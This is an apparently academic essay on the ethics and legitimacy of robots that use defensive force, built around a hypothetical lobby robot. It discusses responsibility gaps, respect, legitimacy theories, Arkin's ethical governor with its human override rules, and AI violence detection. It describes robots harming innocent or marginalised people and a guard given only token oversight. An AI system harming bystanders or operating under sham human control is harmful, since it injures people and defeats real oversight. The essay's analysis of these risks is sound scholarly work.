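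Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, because a person who takes it with a lethal weapon is gambling with other people's lives. That reason seems to apply to non-lethal force too. Someone who accepts the blame for a robot's mistaken pushes is still risking injury to other people. Her acceptance makes it fair to blame her, but the risk is still unfair to the people who might be hurt.

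Chomanski doubts that institutions would hold the volunteers to their promise. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the Pentagon punished nobody. He quotes Amnesty International's finding that American commanders decide whether cases against their own troops go to trial. People chose the target in Kabul, so keeping a human in charge does not guarantee that anyone will answer for a mistake either.

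His other worry is that the promise might make people too cautious. A team at the US Food and Drug Administration was once ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, when reviews took more than two and a half years on average. The team leader's supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective, but refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Similarly, if a building manager will be blamed for every mistaken push but not for a stabbing that the robot could have stopped, she has a strong incentive to switch the robot off.

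The responsibility objection is weaker when nobody dies. Eggert (2023) points out in *Autonomised harming* that a person must be morally responsible to deserve punishment, but not to owe compensation. Compensation can make up for much of the harm of a broken wrist, but a dead person can't receive it. The objection is even weaker for a machine that shoots down rockets, because destroying a rocket wrongs nobody unless the debris lands on someone.

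A defensive purpose only partly answers the worry about a responsibility gap. An attacker who is liable to be pushed has no complaint about it, but defensive machines also harm people by mistake, and those people are mostly the ones left with no one to hold responsible.

### Respect for the person harmed

Some critics would object even if someone always accepted responsibility for a robot's actions. Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, argued that letting an algorithm decide whom to kill treats people as interchangeable targets and leaves them no one to appeal to. The philosopher Peter Asaro holds that only a human may decide to take a life, because the decision requires a kind of judgement that machines lack.

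Sparrow develops this idea in his 2016 paper. He grants that autonomous weapons might pick out submarines, aircraft or tanks in a confined area more reliably than people do. His objection rests on Thomas Nagel's principle that whatever one person intentionally does to another, even in war, should express "an attitude to him rather than just to the situation". A soldier who holds fire because his target may be a civilian is treating that person as someone with rights. When an autonomous weapon attacks, Sparrow says, in a sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die, so the relationship between persons that Nagel requires is missing.

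Sparrow acknowledges that this relationship is missing only if the robot is doing the killing. If the robot is just a tool its user kills with, the user does intend to kill somebody, though not anyone in particular. Whether killing in that way is disrespectful then depends largely on convention, as with many insults. Sparrow thinks even this weaker version of the objection is enough to support a ban.

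A reply with the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), denies that autonomous weapons differ in this way from weapons armies already accept. A bullet has no understanding of what a life is worth. Critics can answer that a person aims the bullet, but an artillery crew may never see the people its shells kill, and few people think artillery is wrong for that reason. Mines also lack this understanding, but they support the defenders of autonomous weapons less well, since Sparrow condemns mines partly because nobody decides whom they kill.

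The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that opponents of autonomous weapons idealise human judgement, and that real soldiers are often frightened, angry or biased. The same point applies to guards, because a guard who swings a baton in a panic is not thinking about his attacker's humanity.

Sparrow replies to such arguments that we can reasonably expect people to spare the innocent every time, even though they often fail. This explains why someone hit by a prejudiced guard can resent the guard in a way that would make no sense with a machine, but not why the victim should prefer the guard to a machine that would have left him alone.

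Simpson and Müller also consider the horror of being hunted by a machine, which they compare to an ancient fear of being eaten by animals. They expect it to fade as robots become familiar, as the reluctance to use self-checkout tills did. Familiarity alone shows only that people have come to accept something. But if Sparrow is right that the disrespect depends on convention, a change in convention would remove part of the wrong as well as the horror. This is one of the few ways public acceptance could help to justify the force. It would not help against the stronger version of the objection, which holds that the wrong is that no one decides.

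The respect objection does not apply to a robot shooting down an unmanned missile, because there is no one inside to disrespect. It is weaker against a robot pushing someone than against a robot killing someone, because a person who has been pushed can still demand an explanation from a human afterwards.

Defensive force also fits Nagel's principle fairly well. The robot pushes the man with the knife because of what he is doing to the resident, and he can see that the push is aimed at him and why. An enemy soldier bombed in his sleep has much less reason to feel that anyone is responding to him. The delivery rider the robot mistakes for an attacker is in a worse position than either, because the robot is responding to something he never did.

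### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, offer two arguments. The first is that no set of rules can capture good moral judgement, so programmers cannot write it into a machine. Moral judgement may require imagination, for example, or the ability to see a fact as morally important. The second is that even a machine that never made a mistake about whom to harm would not be acting for the right reasons.

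Purves and colleagues illustrate the second argument with a sociopathic soldier, who cannot be guided by moral reasons even when he attacks only legitimate targets. Armies cannot screen out every such person, but it would be wrong to fill their ranks with them deliberately. A racist soldier raises the same problem, because his motive seems to taint what he does even when his target is legitimate. Purves and colleagues think that deploying autonomous weapons is like a policy of recruiting such people.

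They don't think this settles the matter, because machines that made far fewer mistakes than soldiers might still be the better choice. They also accept the odd consequence that a mine able to tell soldiers from children would face an objection that an ordinary mine does not, because it would choose whom to kill without having the right reasons. They concede that the more discriminating mine would still spare more civilians. If saving children outweighs the objection so easily, the objection may not be very strong.

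*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both this argument and Sparrow's because they depend on an incoherent idea of the machine. Both seem to need a machine that really makes decisions but is not responsible for them. If the machine does not really decide, then, like a moat, it only carries out decisions that people made earlier, and those people can have good reasons. The residents' association, for example, wants to stop people being stabbed, which is a very good reason to use force.

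But a good reason for adopting a rule does not extend to everything a machine does under it. If the robot reacts to a blade held at someone's throat, it is triggered by roughly what justifies the push. Now suppose its software has learned from past incidents that men in hoods tend to cause trouble, and it pushes a man because of his hood when he happens to be holding a knife to the resident's throat. The man is liable to the push, but the association's reason for the rule doesn't extend to it, and the push is uncomfortably close to what the racist soldier does. So the reply succeeds only if the machine responds to the facts that justify force, and with some learning systems the owners may not be able to tell whether it does.

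Even then, motives may not matter much in a rescue. If a neighbour pulls the man off the resident only because he enjoys hurting people, that reflects badly on his character, but he has still done what anyone would be permitted to do, and the resident would hardly want him to stop. Philosophers disagree about whether intentions affect what is permissible. Purves and colleagues also direct their objection at life-and-death decisions, which leaves out most pushes and nearly all attacks on unmanned objects.

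### Eggert on machines that harm people

Eggert asks whether the principles that govern people who harm others also apply to machines, rather than making the usual comparison of lives saved and lost. She finds several respects in which these principles apply poorly.

One problem is that rights normally correspond to duties. The resident's right not to be stabbed corresponds to the man's duty not to stab her. A robot acts but has no duties, so if it shoves an innocent rider, it is unclear whose duty has been breached. Often the answer will be its owner's or designer's. Eggert is interested in cases where the harm cannot be traced to any human failure, and she considers three ways of describing them:

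- The rider has had bad luck, as if a branch had fallen on him. Eggert rejects this because he had a right not to be shoved, and violating a right should have consequences, such as a duty to compensate him.
- The robot has violated his right even though it had no duty. This follows Judith Jarvis Thomson, who thought that rights could be violated without any moral agent. It would give the rider a stronger claim to compensation. But Jeff McMahan objects that a charging tiger is not bound by morality and so cannot violate rights, and Eggert suspects that robots face the same difficulty.
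- Programmers could make the robot behave as if it had duties. Eggert compares it to a person in a closed room who looks up moral answers in a rulebook. She thinks this is not enough, because complying with a duty involves knowing that one is bound by it.

The robot lacks a capacity that Eggert calls moral receptiveness. It includes noticing that something is morally important, working out what to do when values conflict, even in an unfamiliar situation, and caring about getting it right. Some decisions ought to be difficult, she says, and a good person finds them difficult. Moral receptiveness hardly matters for sorting recycling, but it matters a great deal for sentencing criminals, and nobody would appoint a psychopath as a judge. Eggert argues that people owe it to one another to entrust moral decisions only to agents capable of wanting to do the right thing. This gives them a reason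 not to let machines decide whom to harm, although other considerations might outweigh it.

Her argument also affects whom a machine may harm in someone's defence. People do not have to give up their own lives to save five strangers, because morality lets them favour themselves within limits. A government must value all its citizens' lives equally, so it might have to forbid a self-driving car from favouring its passenger, even if the passenger may favour himself. If the same is true of defence, a robot that acts for a whole building may not do everything a resident may do to defend herself. Even if she may kill an innocent person who endangers her, the robot's owners have no obvious right to prefer her life to his.

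Eggert also thinks that the rules for autonomous weapons must be much stricter than those for soldiers, because soldiers who kill innocent people may have an excuse, such as fear or poor information, and machines cannot be excused. This argument is less convincing, because an excuse makes a person less blameworthy for a wrong act but does not make the act permissible. A frightened soldier and a machine may therefore be breaking the same rule. The argument works better as a demand on designers, since the people who accepted the robot's error rate had months to think about it, while a guard who panics and hits the wrong man has only a second.

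Handing an otherwise wrong act to a machine might even make it permissible. Many philosophers think it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would kill five people, partly because the pusher would be using him as a means. If only a moral agent can commit that wrong, a robot that pushed the man would not commit it. The equivalent in the lobby would be a robot that knocks the attacker over by throwing a bystander at him.

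Eggert suggests avoiding the puzzle by basing rules on the rights of possible victims, such as a rule never to kill civilians. A simpler answer may be that people who programmed a robot to throw bystanders would themselves be using those bystanders as a means.

She is more cautious about responsibility than Sparrow. She thinks being able to put wrongs right has value in itself, so if two arrangements do equal harm, the one in which someone can answer for it is better. But she calls it "fetishistic" to prefer more harm just because someone could be held to account for it. She does not say how much harm reduction would outweigh the loss of accountability.

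### The objections in the lobby

The association can meet most of the responsibility objection by keeping its robot simple. A robot that applies a fixed rule and has a measured error rate is more like Sparrow's artillery than his aircraft. The people who adopted the rule can answer for the riders it shoves, and the association can name someone to hear complaints and pay compensation. A robot that kept revising its own criteria for identifying attackers would be harder to answer for, but it might also be better at telling a stabbing from a harmless scene such as a birthday party. Sensitivity to context therefore conflicts with human responsibility, and the association will probably have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

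Respect is little reason to forbid a robot from pushing someone to save another person from a knife. It does entitle the person pushed to have a human being explain why, and that claim is stronger if the robot was wrong. The objection from respect would be much harder to set aside if the association wanted the robot to be able to kill, because the person owed the explanation would be dead.

The argument from moral reasons matters mainly for how the association words its rule. Under a rule like "use reasonable force", a machine that cannot care about the resident or her attacker decides how much danger she should face to spare him an injury. The members could decide that themselves in March, but only crudely and without knowing who will be involved.

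Eggert's argument raises a problem that better wording would not fix. If the man with the knife is delusional, pushing him may be justified only as the lesser evil, which is one of the kinds of decision where Eggert thinks moral receptiveness matters most. The robot cannot tell whether the man is delusional, and a guard with only a few seconds to decide probably couldn't either, but the guard could at least understand what was at stake if he got it wrong.

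## Whether openness and public approval can make delegated force legitimate

Even if a robot always pushed the right person for the right reasons, whoever put it in the lobby would still need the authority to do so. Political philosophers have mostly asked what entitles a state to enforce its rules, and not all of their answers apply to an apartment building. They disagree about whose agreement the building's association needs and how much it has to disclose.

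### What the association would need

According to consent theories, which go back to John Locke, an authority is legitimate only if the people under it have agreed to it. The resident agreed if her lease has a clause about the robot. The delivery rider signed nothing, so the association would have to argue that he tacitly agreed by walking past the sign, much as some philosophers say that people consent to a state by living in it. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives two reasons to doubt similar claims about the users of online platforms. First, consent counts only when a person has a reasonable alternative, and a rider who refuses to enter buildings with robots may lose his job. Second, no one can consent to burdens that fall on someone else, so the residents' signatures do not legitimize force against the rider.

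David Estlund's version of the theory treats some refusals as void. A rider might be wrong to refuse a tiny risk of being shoved when the robot might save a life, but then legitimacy depends on how small the risk is and how many lives the robot saves, and the rider's agreement no longer matters. John Simmons makes a similar complaint about theories of hypothetical consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks they confuse showing that an institution is morally defensible with showing that it has a right to rule particular people.

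In democratic theories, legitimacy depends on how people reached the decision. Enoch, in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, describes a legitimate state as one that may enforce its commands "owing to the process by which they were produced". On accounts that stress participation, the process must let everyone relevant take part as an equal. A meeting of the association fails this test because the riders cannot vote. A city council would come closer, since most riders probably live in the city, but a tourist would still have no say.

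In public-justification theories, legitimacy depends on whether the people subject to the force could reasonably accept the reasons for it, whether or not they voted. A rider could accept force used to stop stabbings, but not force used because bruising a few riders is cheaper than hiring a guard. Followers of John Rawls usually look for reasons that all reasonable people share. Others, such as Gerald Gaus, require only that everyone has some reason to accept the rule. Residents might accept it for their own safety, and riders because thieves rob them in lobbies. Public justification is the most promising of these theories for someone with no vote, but somebody else still decides what he could reasonably accept.

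On Joseph Raz's "service conception", someone has authority over a person if that person would act better on the reasons he already has by following the authority's directives than by relying on his own judgement. The man with the knife already has excellent reasons to stop, so he will act on them better if he obeys when the robot says "drop it". A bystander told to stand clear may also do well to obey if the robot can see the knife and she can't. Raz adds that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself, which is surely true of a stabbing.

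This seems to give the robot authority rather easily. *The Role of Authority* objects that being able to do an authority's job is not enough to have the authority. A retired judge might settle her neighbours' quarrels better than they could, but that would not entitle her to issue rulings. Raz's theory is also mainly about when people should obey. It explains why the bystander should stand clear, but the robot may need a further justification to push her if she doesn't.

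One of Raz's conditions does bear on openness, because it requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs that the authority is legitimate. Placani calls this the knowability condition and criticises it in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. If a floor-cleaning machine orders a rider to lie down, the rider has no idea whether the machine is reliable. On this condition, even a very reliable robot has no authority over people who cannot find out that it is reliable.

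### Explanations owed to the public

Lazar makes openness a requirement of legitimacy in its own right. He distinguishes what power is used for, how it is used and who uses it. Stopping stabbings may be a good purpose, but the association must also act within known limits, treat like cases alike and let people challenge its decisions, and it must have been authorised to act at all. From there he argues roughly as follows:

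1. When the stakes are high, people who govern others must do so in the right way and with the right to do it.
2. They meet this standard only if the community that authorises them can tell that they do.
3. The community can tell only if those in power can explain their decisions.

The second step is the contentious one, because a secretive government might happen to follow all its own rules. Lazar replies that people who cannot tell whether a government is treating them as equals are not in an equal relationship with it. He also imagines a town that picks 100 litter constables at random, tells only the people chosen, and keeps no record. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up litter he did not drop. Lazar thinks that because the constable cannot prove her appointment, she has given him no reason to obey, and the town's attempt to authorise her has failed. The robot would be in the same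 position as the constable if the association had adopted its rule in a meeting and kept no minutes.

On this argument, the association owes explanations mainly to the political community, not to the person who was pushed. If the robot rightly pushes the man with the knife but nobody authorised it, he may have no complaint, but his neighbours would, because they have a right to decide who uses power over them. Lazar requires only that the association be able to explain a push when asked, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen can follow, and explaining the system as a whole will often be enough.

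A natural objection is that people care more about accuracy than understanding, since most patients would take a drug that works better over one that doctors understand better. Lazar answers that patients can rely on clinical trials, on doctors they have reason to trust, and on doctor and patient wanting the same thing. The lobby robot does worse on all three counts. Nobody can run a trial that randomly assigns people to be stabbed, and the residents' interest in quick intervention conflicts with the riders' interest in not being shoved. But testers could stage attacks to measure some of the robot's errors, so its case differs from medicine in degree.

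It is debatable whether an apartment building's association governs anyone in Lazar's sense. He defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works, which the association does on a small scale. He also allows the standards to relax when less is at stake, so a robot that only blocks people would need less explanation than one that can break an arm.

#### When the rule does not explain the push

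Posting the rule at the entrance would be enough if the robot simply applied it, but not if the robot must judge what counts as an attack. Suppose the rule is "push anyone who attacks a person", and the robot has learned from thousands of videos what an attack looks like. The posted rule then omits what matters most to the rider, which is what the robot will mistake for an attack.

Lazar cites Australia's "Robodebt" scheme as a system that did not follow its official rules. It automatically sent thousands of people notices to repay benefits, and a later lawsuit revealed that it was using an income-averaging rule it should not have applied. No one could have learned this by reading the benefit rules, and Robodebt was presumably much simpler than a learned system for recognising violence.

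He does not ask for an account of every calculation inside such a system. The association could publish what videos the robot learned from, who chose them, and who decided how confident it must be before it pushes. It could run the same scene with the people's skin colour changed to see whether the robot treats them the same, or with the lights slightly dimmed to see whether its decision changes. The riders would learn a good deal from these tests, but not everything, because a system can pick up on race through clothing or posture even when its data doesn't label anyone's race.

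The association could also have a person review each push. *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy* recommends something similar, arguing that public bodies that use machine learning need institutions around it to ensure that people have access to reasons. The reviewer could watch the recording and explain why the push was justified, but that might not be why the robot pushed. If it had reacted to the man's hood, the next man in a hood would still be in danger. Lazar makes a related point when he separates justifications from explanations. A justification shows that the decision was right, but not how anyone reached it.

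#### Openness and evasion

A published rule can also help attackers. An attacker who knows that the robot reacts to a blade within a metre of someone can bring a hammer instead. Lazar accepts that secrecy is sometimes necessary, and suggests giving the full explanation to the public's representatives in a secure setting, as armies should do with their use of AI. The association could post what the robot may do and its record of mistakes, but show the exact triggers only to a city inspector. The riders would have to trust the inspector, but they would still have the warning sign and a way to complain.

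Evasion is also less of a problem for a defensive robot than for a search engine. A man who keeps his knife away from everyone to avoid triggering the robot is behaving as the rule is meant to make him behave. The association needs to hide only the details that would let him remain dangerous, such as a blind spot behind the lift or a failure to recognise strangling. It should also fix these flaws, since an attacker may discover them without reading about them.

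### Whose approval counts

The moral effect of approval depends on whether it comes from the resident, the rider or the man with the knife. The resident's approval matters because she can refuse to be defended. She can also accept some risk to herself, such as being knocked over by the robot as it reaches for the man, but she cannot accept that risk on the rider's behalf.

An attacker's objection carries no weight against necessary and proportionate force, since it would be odd if he could veto his victim's rescue. But nobody knows in advance who will attack someone, and a resident may reasonably worry that it will be her own son during a psychotic episode. People therefore have a legitimate interest in limiting what the robot does to attackers. A majority vote to let the robot break bones also does not make an attacker liable to that injury.

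The people whom the robot is likely to misjudge have the most to lose from its errors, and there may be very few of them. Suppose the building has 200 residents and 20 regular riders, and the robot shoves two people a year by mistake. Nine in ten of these mistakes fall on riders, who arrive in a hurry wearing helmets. Over ten years, a rider can expect 0.9 mistaken shoves, 90 times as many as a resident. If everyone votes according to self-interest, the robot is approved by 200 votes to 20, so giving the riders a vote lowers approval from 100 to 91 per cent without changing the outcome.

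Unequal risk is not always unjust. People who live beside a fire station are more likely to be hit by a fire engine, but few would say that the town wrongs them by having a station there. They may need the fire brigade too, and the town presumably cannot put out fires without driving engines past somebody's house. The riders, by contrast, get little from the robot, and the association could reduce their risk by retraining it on people in helmets or making it wait for stronger evidence, though this would place some burden on the residents. Residents can reasonably vote to choose among several fair ways of sharing the risk, but a larger majority would not make it fair for the association to refuse these changes because residents would rather not bear the burden.

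This problem is more serious when society already treats the minority badly. Tommie Shelby, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that institutions often lack legitimacy from the point of view of oppressed minorities, who rightly see the social order as unjust. If guards have always stopped the same young men in the lobby, a robot trained on the guards' reports may well keep stopping them, and most residents may never notice.

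Approval may also rest on ignorance. Lazar compares authorising secret power to consenting to something without knowing what it is, and doubts that either has much moral effect. Residents who approve of the robot because they have never heard about the riders have not approved of the robot as it actually is.

An association could manufacture approval too. Boehmer (2024) reports evidence that people generally see algorithms' decisions as less legitimate than humans', and that adding a human may make a system seem more legitimate even when its decisions get worse. The association could win support by giving a guard a screen and a stop button that she has no time to press. If she does sometimes stop the robot when it is right, residents will be happier with the system but less safe. One test of such approval is whether people would still approve if they knew how much the guard can actually do.

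### Acts that only officials can perform

In *A Public Conception of Political Authority*, the legal scholars Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel argue that even good rules, chosen by fair procedures and with everyone's consent, can be tyrannical. Their example is from the Book of Exodus, where, on the traditional reading, the Israelites promise to obey God's laws before hearing them. The laws may be just, and each person may have had an equal say in accepting them, but Dorfman and Harel hold that they were made for the Israelites but not in their name. To act in people's name, an authority must decide from their perspective, so that they can regard its decisions as their own and take some responsibility for them.

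In *The Case Against Privatization*, Dorfman and Harel conclude that some acts, including punishment and war in a state's defence, have their value only when officials perform them. Punishment is such an act because it expresses the community's condemnation. If a private company locks up a convict exactly as the court ordered, they argue, it has conformed to the state's order without executing it, so the imprisonment is not really the state's act.

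Dorfman and Harel (2024), in *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that decisions by AI systems do not count as public. On their account, an official does not need to ask politicians what to do at every moment, but she must belong to a community that works out together what the public interest requires and stays open to political direction. Public decisions must also be transparent and open to participation and challenge, and they think AI systems often fall short for structural reasons that better technology will not remove. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) similarly suggests that its concerns about public administration would remain even if bias and opacity were cured. If these arguments are right, a state could publish everything about its robot and the robot's use of force would still not count as the state's own.

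Dorfman and Harel's argument probably does not apply to the lobby. Volokh (2026), in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, points out that the law lets private people defend themselves, make citizen's arrests and detain suspected shoplifters, and that Dorfman and Harel never fully explain why such force need not be public. Their treatment of war suggests an explanation. They exempt humanitarian intervention because its purpose does not depend on any state, so anyone may pursue it. Saving a woman from a stabbing seems to be the same kind of purpose. Their argument would apply more clearly if the robot held the man down for an hour to punish him, or if it belonged to an army.

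Volokh's other objections to Dorfman and Harel's view of private contractors are useful for assessing a state-owned robot. One is that juries decide whether people go to prison, though they have no continuing community and politicians may not direct them. Dorfman and Harel also accept independent agencies, because the public may choose to keep politicians out when political control would serve it badly. Volokh replies that this exception could be broad enough to leave little of the rule. A city could say that it chose a robot because politicians cannot help during a stabbing.

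Dorfman and Harel could answer that the members of an agency still use their judgement on the public's behalf, which a machine cannot do. How much this matters depends on how much discretion the machine has. A traffic light doesn't have to see things from the citizens' perspective, because the officials who set its timings have already done so. A police robot is fairly similar if it follows a narrow rule that officials review and revise. Dorfman and Harel's objection is harder to answer if the robot's rule is as loose as "use reasonable force".

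Volokh also doubts that anyone can really act in the name of millions of people who disagree. He thinks representative government always acts for them. A more modest position is that the public must at least authorise the arrangement. In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) argues that a society's autonomy depends on its authorising certain decisions, and that advocates of handing them to AI neglect this. Such authorisation does not require an official to perform each act, so it could cover a robot's acts.

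### Two robots

Suppose a city holds a referendum on robots for the lobbies of its public buildings. The proposal explains how the robot works and how often it is wrong, in language any voter can follow. The robot can tell a cake knife from a weapon in use, detects when an attacker gives up, and never pushes harder than it has to. It pushes most people only when it estimates at least a 95 per cent chance that they are attacking someone. For people who look homeless, the threshold is 50 per cent. If its estimates are accurate, up to half of the people it pushes under the lower threshold may not have been attacking anyone, compared with at most one in twenty of the others it pushes. Homeless people can vote in the referendum, and nine in ten voters approve the proposal.

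The robot is open, sensitive to context and popular, but it still treats homeless people unjustly. Rawls would point out that legitimate institutions can be unjust, since legitimacy is a weaker standard than justice. But most of the theories limit how unjust a legitimate institution can be. Locke thought that no consent could legitimise an authority that broke natural law, and *A Public Conception of Political Authority* makes minimal justice a necessary condition of legitimacy. Halving the evidence needed to use force on people because they are poor plausibly falls below that minimum.

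Someone could defend the three-part claim by arguing that the robot is not truly sensitive to context, because looking homeless has nothing to do with whether force is justified. But sensitivity to context would then include most of what justifies force. The robot would have to be just in addition to being open and popular, and its openness and popularity would not make it just.

The vote may not even oblige a homeless man to put up with the push. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *On Killing Government Agents in Self-Defense* (2014) argues that people may kill a democratic government's agents in self-defence under the same conditions as they may kill civilians. If that is right, shoving a robot back should be much easier to justify.

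Suppose the residents in the original building vote four to one against the robot, and the manager installs it anyway, disguised as an ordinary floor cleaner. Over five years it pushes three people. Each was attacking someone who wanted help, and nothing milder would have worked. Everyone thinks bad steering caused the collisions.

None of the three attackers has a complaint, because the robot did only what any neighbour could have done. But the residents can complain that the manager overruled a decision that was theirs to make. They also cannot find out whether the fourth push will be as good as the first three. Brinkmann notes that an otherwise illegitimate institution may still be allowed to do certain justified things, and this seems true of the robot.

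Secrecy could still make a push wrong if a sign at the entrance would have deterred one of the attackers, because the manager would then have chosen not to use a milder means that was available. The example works only for attackers whom no sign would have stopped.

### Which conditions are necessary

The example of the city's robot shows that transparency, context sensitivity and endorsement are not enough, even together. At a minimum, the force must also meet the ordinary standards for defending someone, and the risk of mistakes must be fairly distributed. Together, these conditions may be enough for a building, but Dorfman and Harel would still want officials to carry out punishment and war.

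A single defensive push by a robot can be permissible without openness or public approval, unless a warning would have made the push unnecessary. The victim's refusal can make the push impermissible, but that is different from the public voting against it. The robot doesn't strictly need to be sensitive to context either, since a crude robot may be right by luck. A standing arrangement that lets a robot use force cannot rely on luck, so the robot must be sensitive to context unless people have confined it to a place where hardly anything can go wrong.

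Standing arrangements also need public rules and records. Lazar and Raz reach this conclusion from different starting points, which gives us some reason to believe it. The case for democratic authorisation is strong but more open to dispute, because a follower of Raz might accept the robot without a vote if people could know that it served them well. How formal the authorisation must be probably depends on the stakes. A shopkeeper whose robot only blocks the door hardly needs a public vote, but a police force that wants robots able to kill should need the approval of elected representatives. San Francisco's supervisors have voted on whether to allow police to use such robots.

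A favourable survey does not authorise a robot to use force, because the respondents are not making a decision. Their opinions can be evidence, especially if they have dealt with the robot. If the riders say that it keeps shoving them, the association learns something about its error rate that it could not learn from 200 contented residents.

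## What a defending robot would have to judge, and how often it would be wrong

Before installing the robot, the association should want to know how often it would shove the wrong person, rather than learning this later from riders' complaints. That depends on how many things the robot has to judge correctly, how reliably it can do so, and how rare attacks in a lobby are.

### Six judgements in a few seconds

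When the man seizes the resident, the robot has to settle at least six things:

- Who is attacking. If the resident has just wrenched the knife out of the man's hand, a robot that looks for the person with the blade will push her.
- What the people intend. Cooney and colleagues note that the robot would have to tell real attacks from jokes, skits and play-fighting. Weapons don't settle the matter, since an attacker can disguise a weapon or pick up a rock.
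- Whether harm is imminent. A man who shouts with a knife in his belt may be a second from using it, or may never touch it.
- Whether she can get away safely. This depends on whether the lift is open, how fast she can run, and whether she would be leaving a child behind.
- How little force would work. The robot might not have to push at all if it could throw a net, spray sticky foam, dazzle the man or make an unbearable noise.
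- When to stop. An attacker may pretend to give up and then start again.

If the robot got each of the six judgements right 95 per cent of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all six right only about 74 per cent of the time. Some mistakes would be harmless, but pushing the wrong person would not be.

The robot also has to judge its own abilities. Cooney and colleagues mention a security robot that slipped on stairs in 2017 and fell into a fountain.

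*Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (2021) describes a hypothetical police drone that sees a woman shoot a man with a rifle and stuns her with a Taser, when the two are only playing airsoft. People make such mistakes too. The paper cites a real case in Sweden, where three police officers shot dead a disabled man who was carrying a toy gun.

### Arkin's ethical governor

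Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech designed probably the best-known system for keeping an armed robot within moral rules. They call it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the machinery that carries it out, and it can block any lethal action. In their simulated military drone, it works roughly like this:

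1. The drone's sensors and outside intelligence supply statements such as "the target is an enemy convoy" or "the target is near a hospital". The drone must be more certain of the target's identity than a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. The governor checks the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the orders for the mission. If even one applies, the drone may not fire.
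3. It then checks the obligations. The absence of a prohibition is not enough, because the drone may fire only if some rule of the mission requires it to.
4. It searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that would destroy the target with the least damage to civilians and buildings. It compares that damage with the most that people have agreed to allow for a target of this importance.
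5. If any check fails, the drone holds fire and reports the reason.

In one simulation, the drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. They are legitimate targets inside the permitted zone, but cemeteries count as cultural property, so the governor blocks the attack. In another, a convoy has stopped between a hospital and an apartment building, with a taxi nearby. The governor finds a release point that spares both buildings, though the bomb may kill the people in the taxi.

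Humans are involved before and after these checks. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a "responsibility adviser", a program that an operator must go through before the mission. It checks her training, shows her every obligation in plain language along with relevant past cases, and makes her accept each obligation separately. She also reviews any prohibitions that have changed since her training, then types her name to accept responsibility. The paper offers this as an answer to Sparrow's responsibility gap and, to support it, rules out letting the robot change through learning during a mission.

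A single operator can override the governor to stop the drone from firing at once. Overriding it to make the drone fire against a prohibition takes two people, and the system reports them to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues think it may be wiser to leave out this second override, so that human intervention can only prevent an attack.

Arkin told Robohub that he believed the same framework could govern service robots, and that his group had developed a health-care version to help manage the relationship between a patient and a carer. The association could adapt it fairly easily, with a prohibition such as "never push anyone near the stairs" and an obligation such as "push anyone holding a blade against someone who cannot get away". In March, the chair would have to read and accept each rule by name. The one difficulty is that holding back is less clearly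 the safe choice in a lobby, where the resident may be stabbed while the robot does nothing.

### Would a fearless robot do better?

Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots could eventually behave better in war than soldiers do. A robot has no life to lose and feels no fear or anger, so it can wait when the target is uncertain. It could also avoid what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin says this probably contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

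He compares robots with how soldiers actually behave. In a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines serving in Iraq, about 10 per cent reported mistreating civilians by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily, and 17 per cent thought that all civilians should be treated as insurgents. Sparrow objects that "better than humans typically do" is a controversial standard, because it assumes that essentially only consequences matter. Even by that standard, the absence of fear would prevent only some mistakes. A robot would not hit someone out of panic, but if it mistook a cake knife for a weapon, it would still push the guest holding it.

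The governor does not help with that mistake, because its checks begin only after another system has identified the target. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, calls it a "back-end system" that relies on information from other systems, which had yet to be developed. Arkin himself lists telling combatants from civilians among the "daunting problems remaining".

Sharkey adds that the laws of war do not define "civilian" in a way a programmer could use. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and a 1977 protocol defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. "Attacker" is no easier to define, because the robot would need to know which side of a fight was in the right.

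Sharkey also distinguishes two problems of proportionality. The easy one is choosing the weapon that does the least damage, and software already helps with it. The hard one is deciding whether the attack is worth any damage at all. Arkin's governor solves the easy problem by searching through the available weapons, but for the hard one it looks up an answer in a table that people filled in before the case arose.

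In 2012 Sharkey suspected that machines might never match humans at recognizing who is a legitimate target. Machines have improved a great deal since then, so recent tests are a better guide than his prediction.

### Tests of whether AI can recognise an attack

AI systems can now tell fairly well that something violent is happening. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video*, Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026) gave a model the picture and sound of 799 clips, mostly from films and online videos, and asked whether a security operator needed to look at each one. It scored 0.968 on F1, a measure that combines missed violence with false alarms and equals 1 when there are neither. That works out to about 32 mistakes.

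This would be very useful to a guard who has to choose which screen to watch. But the violence included riots, explosions and car crashes, which hardly anyone would mistake for harmless events. Sound may also help less in a lobby than it did here. When Mokhtari and colleagues compared a standard sound-recognition program with a person's judgement, the program detected a violent sound in 76 per cent of the shooting segments where the person had relied on sound, but in only 25 per cent of the fighting segments.

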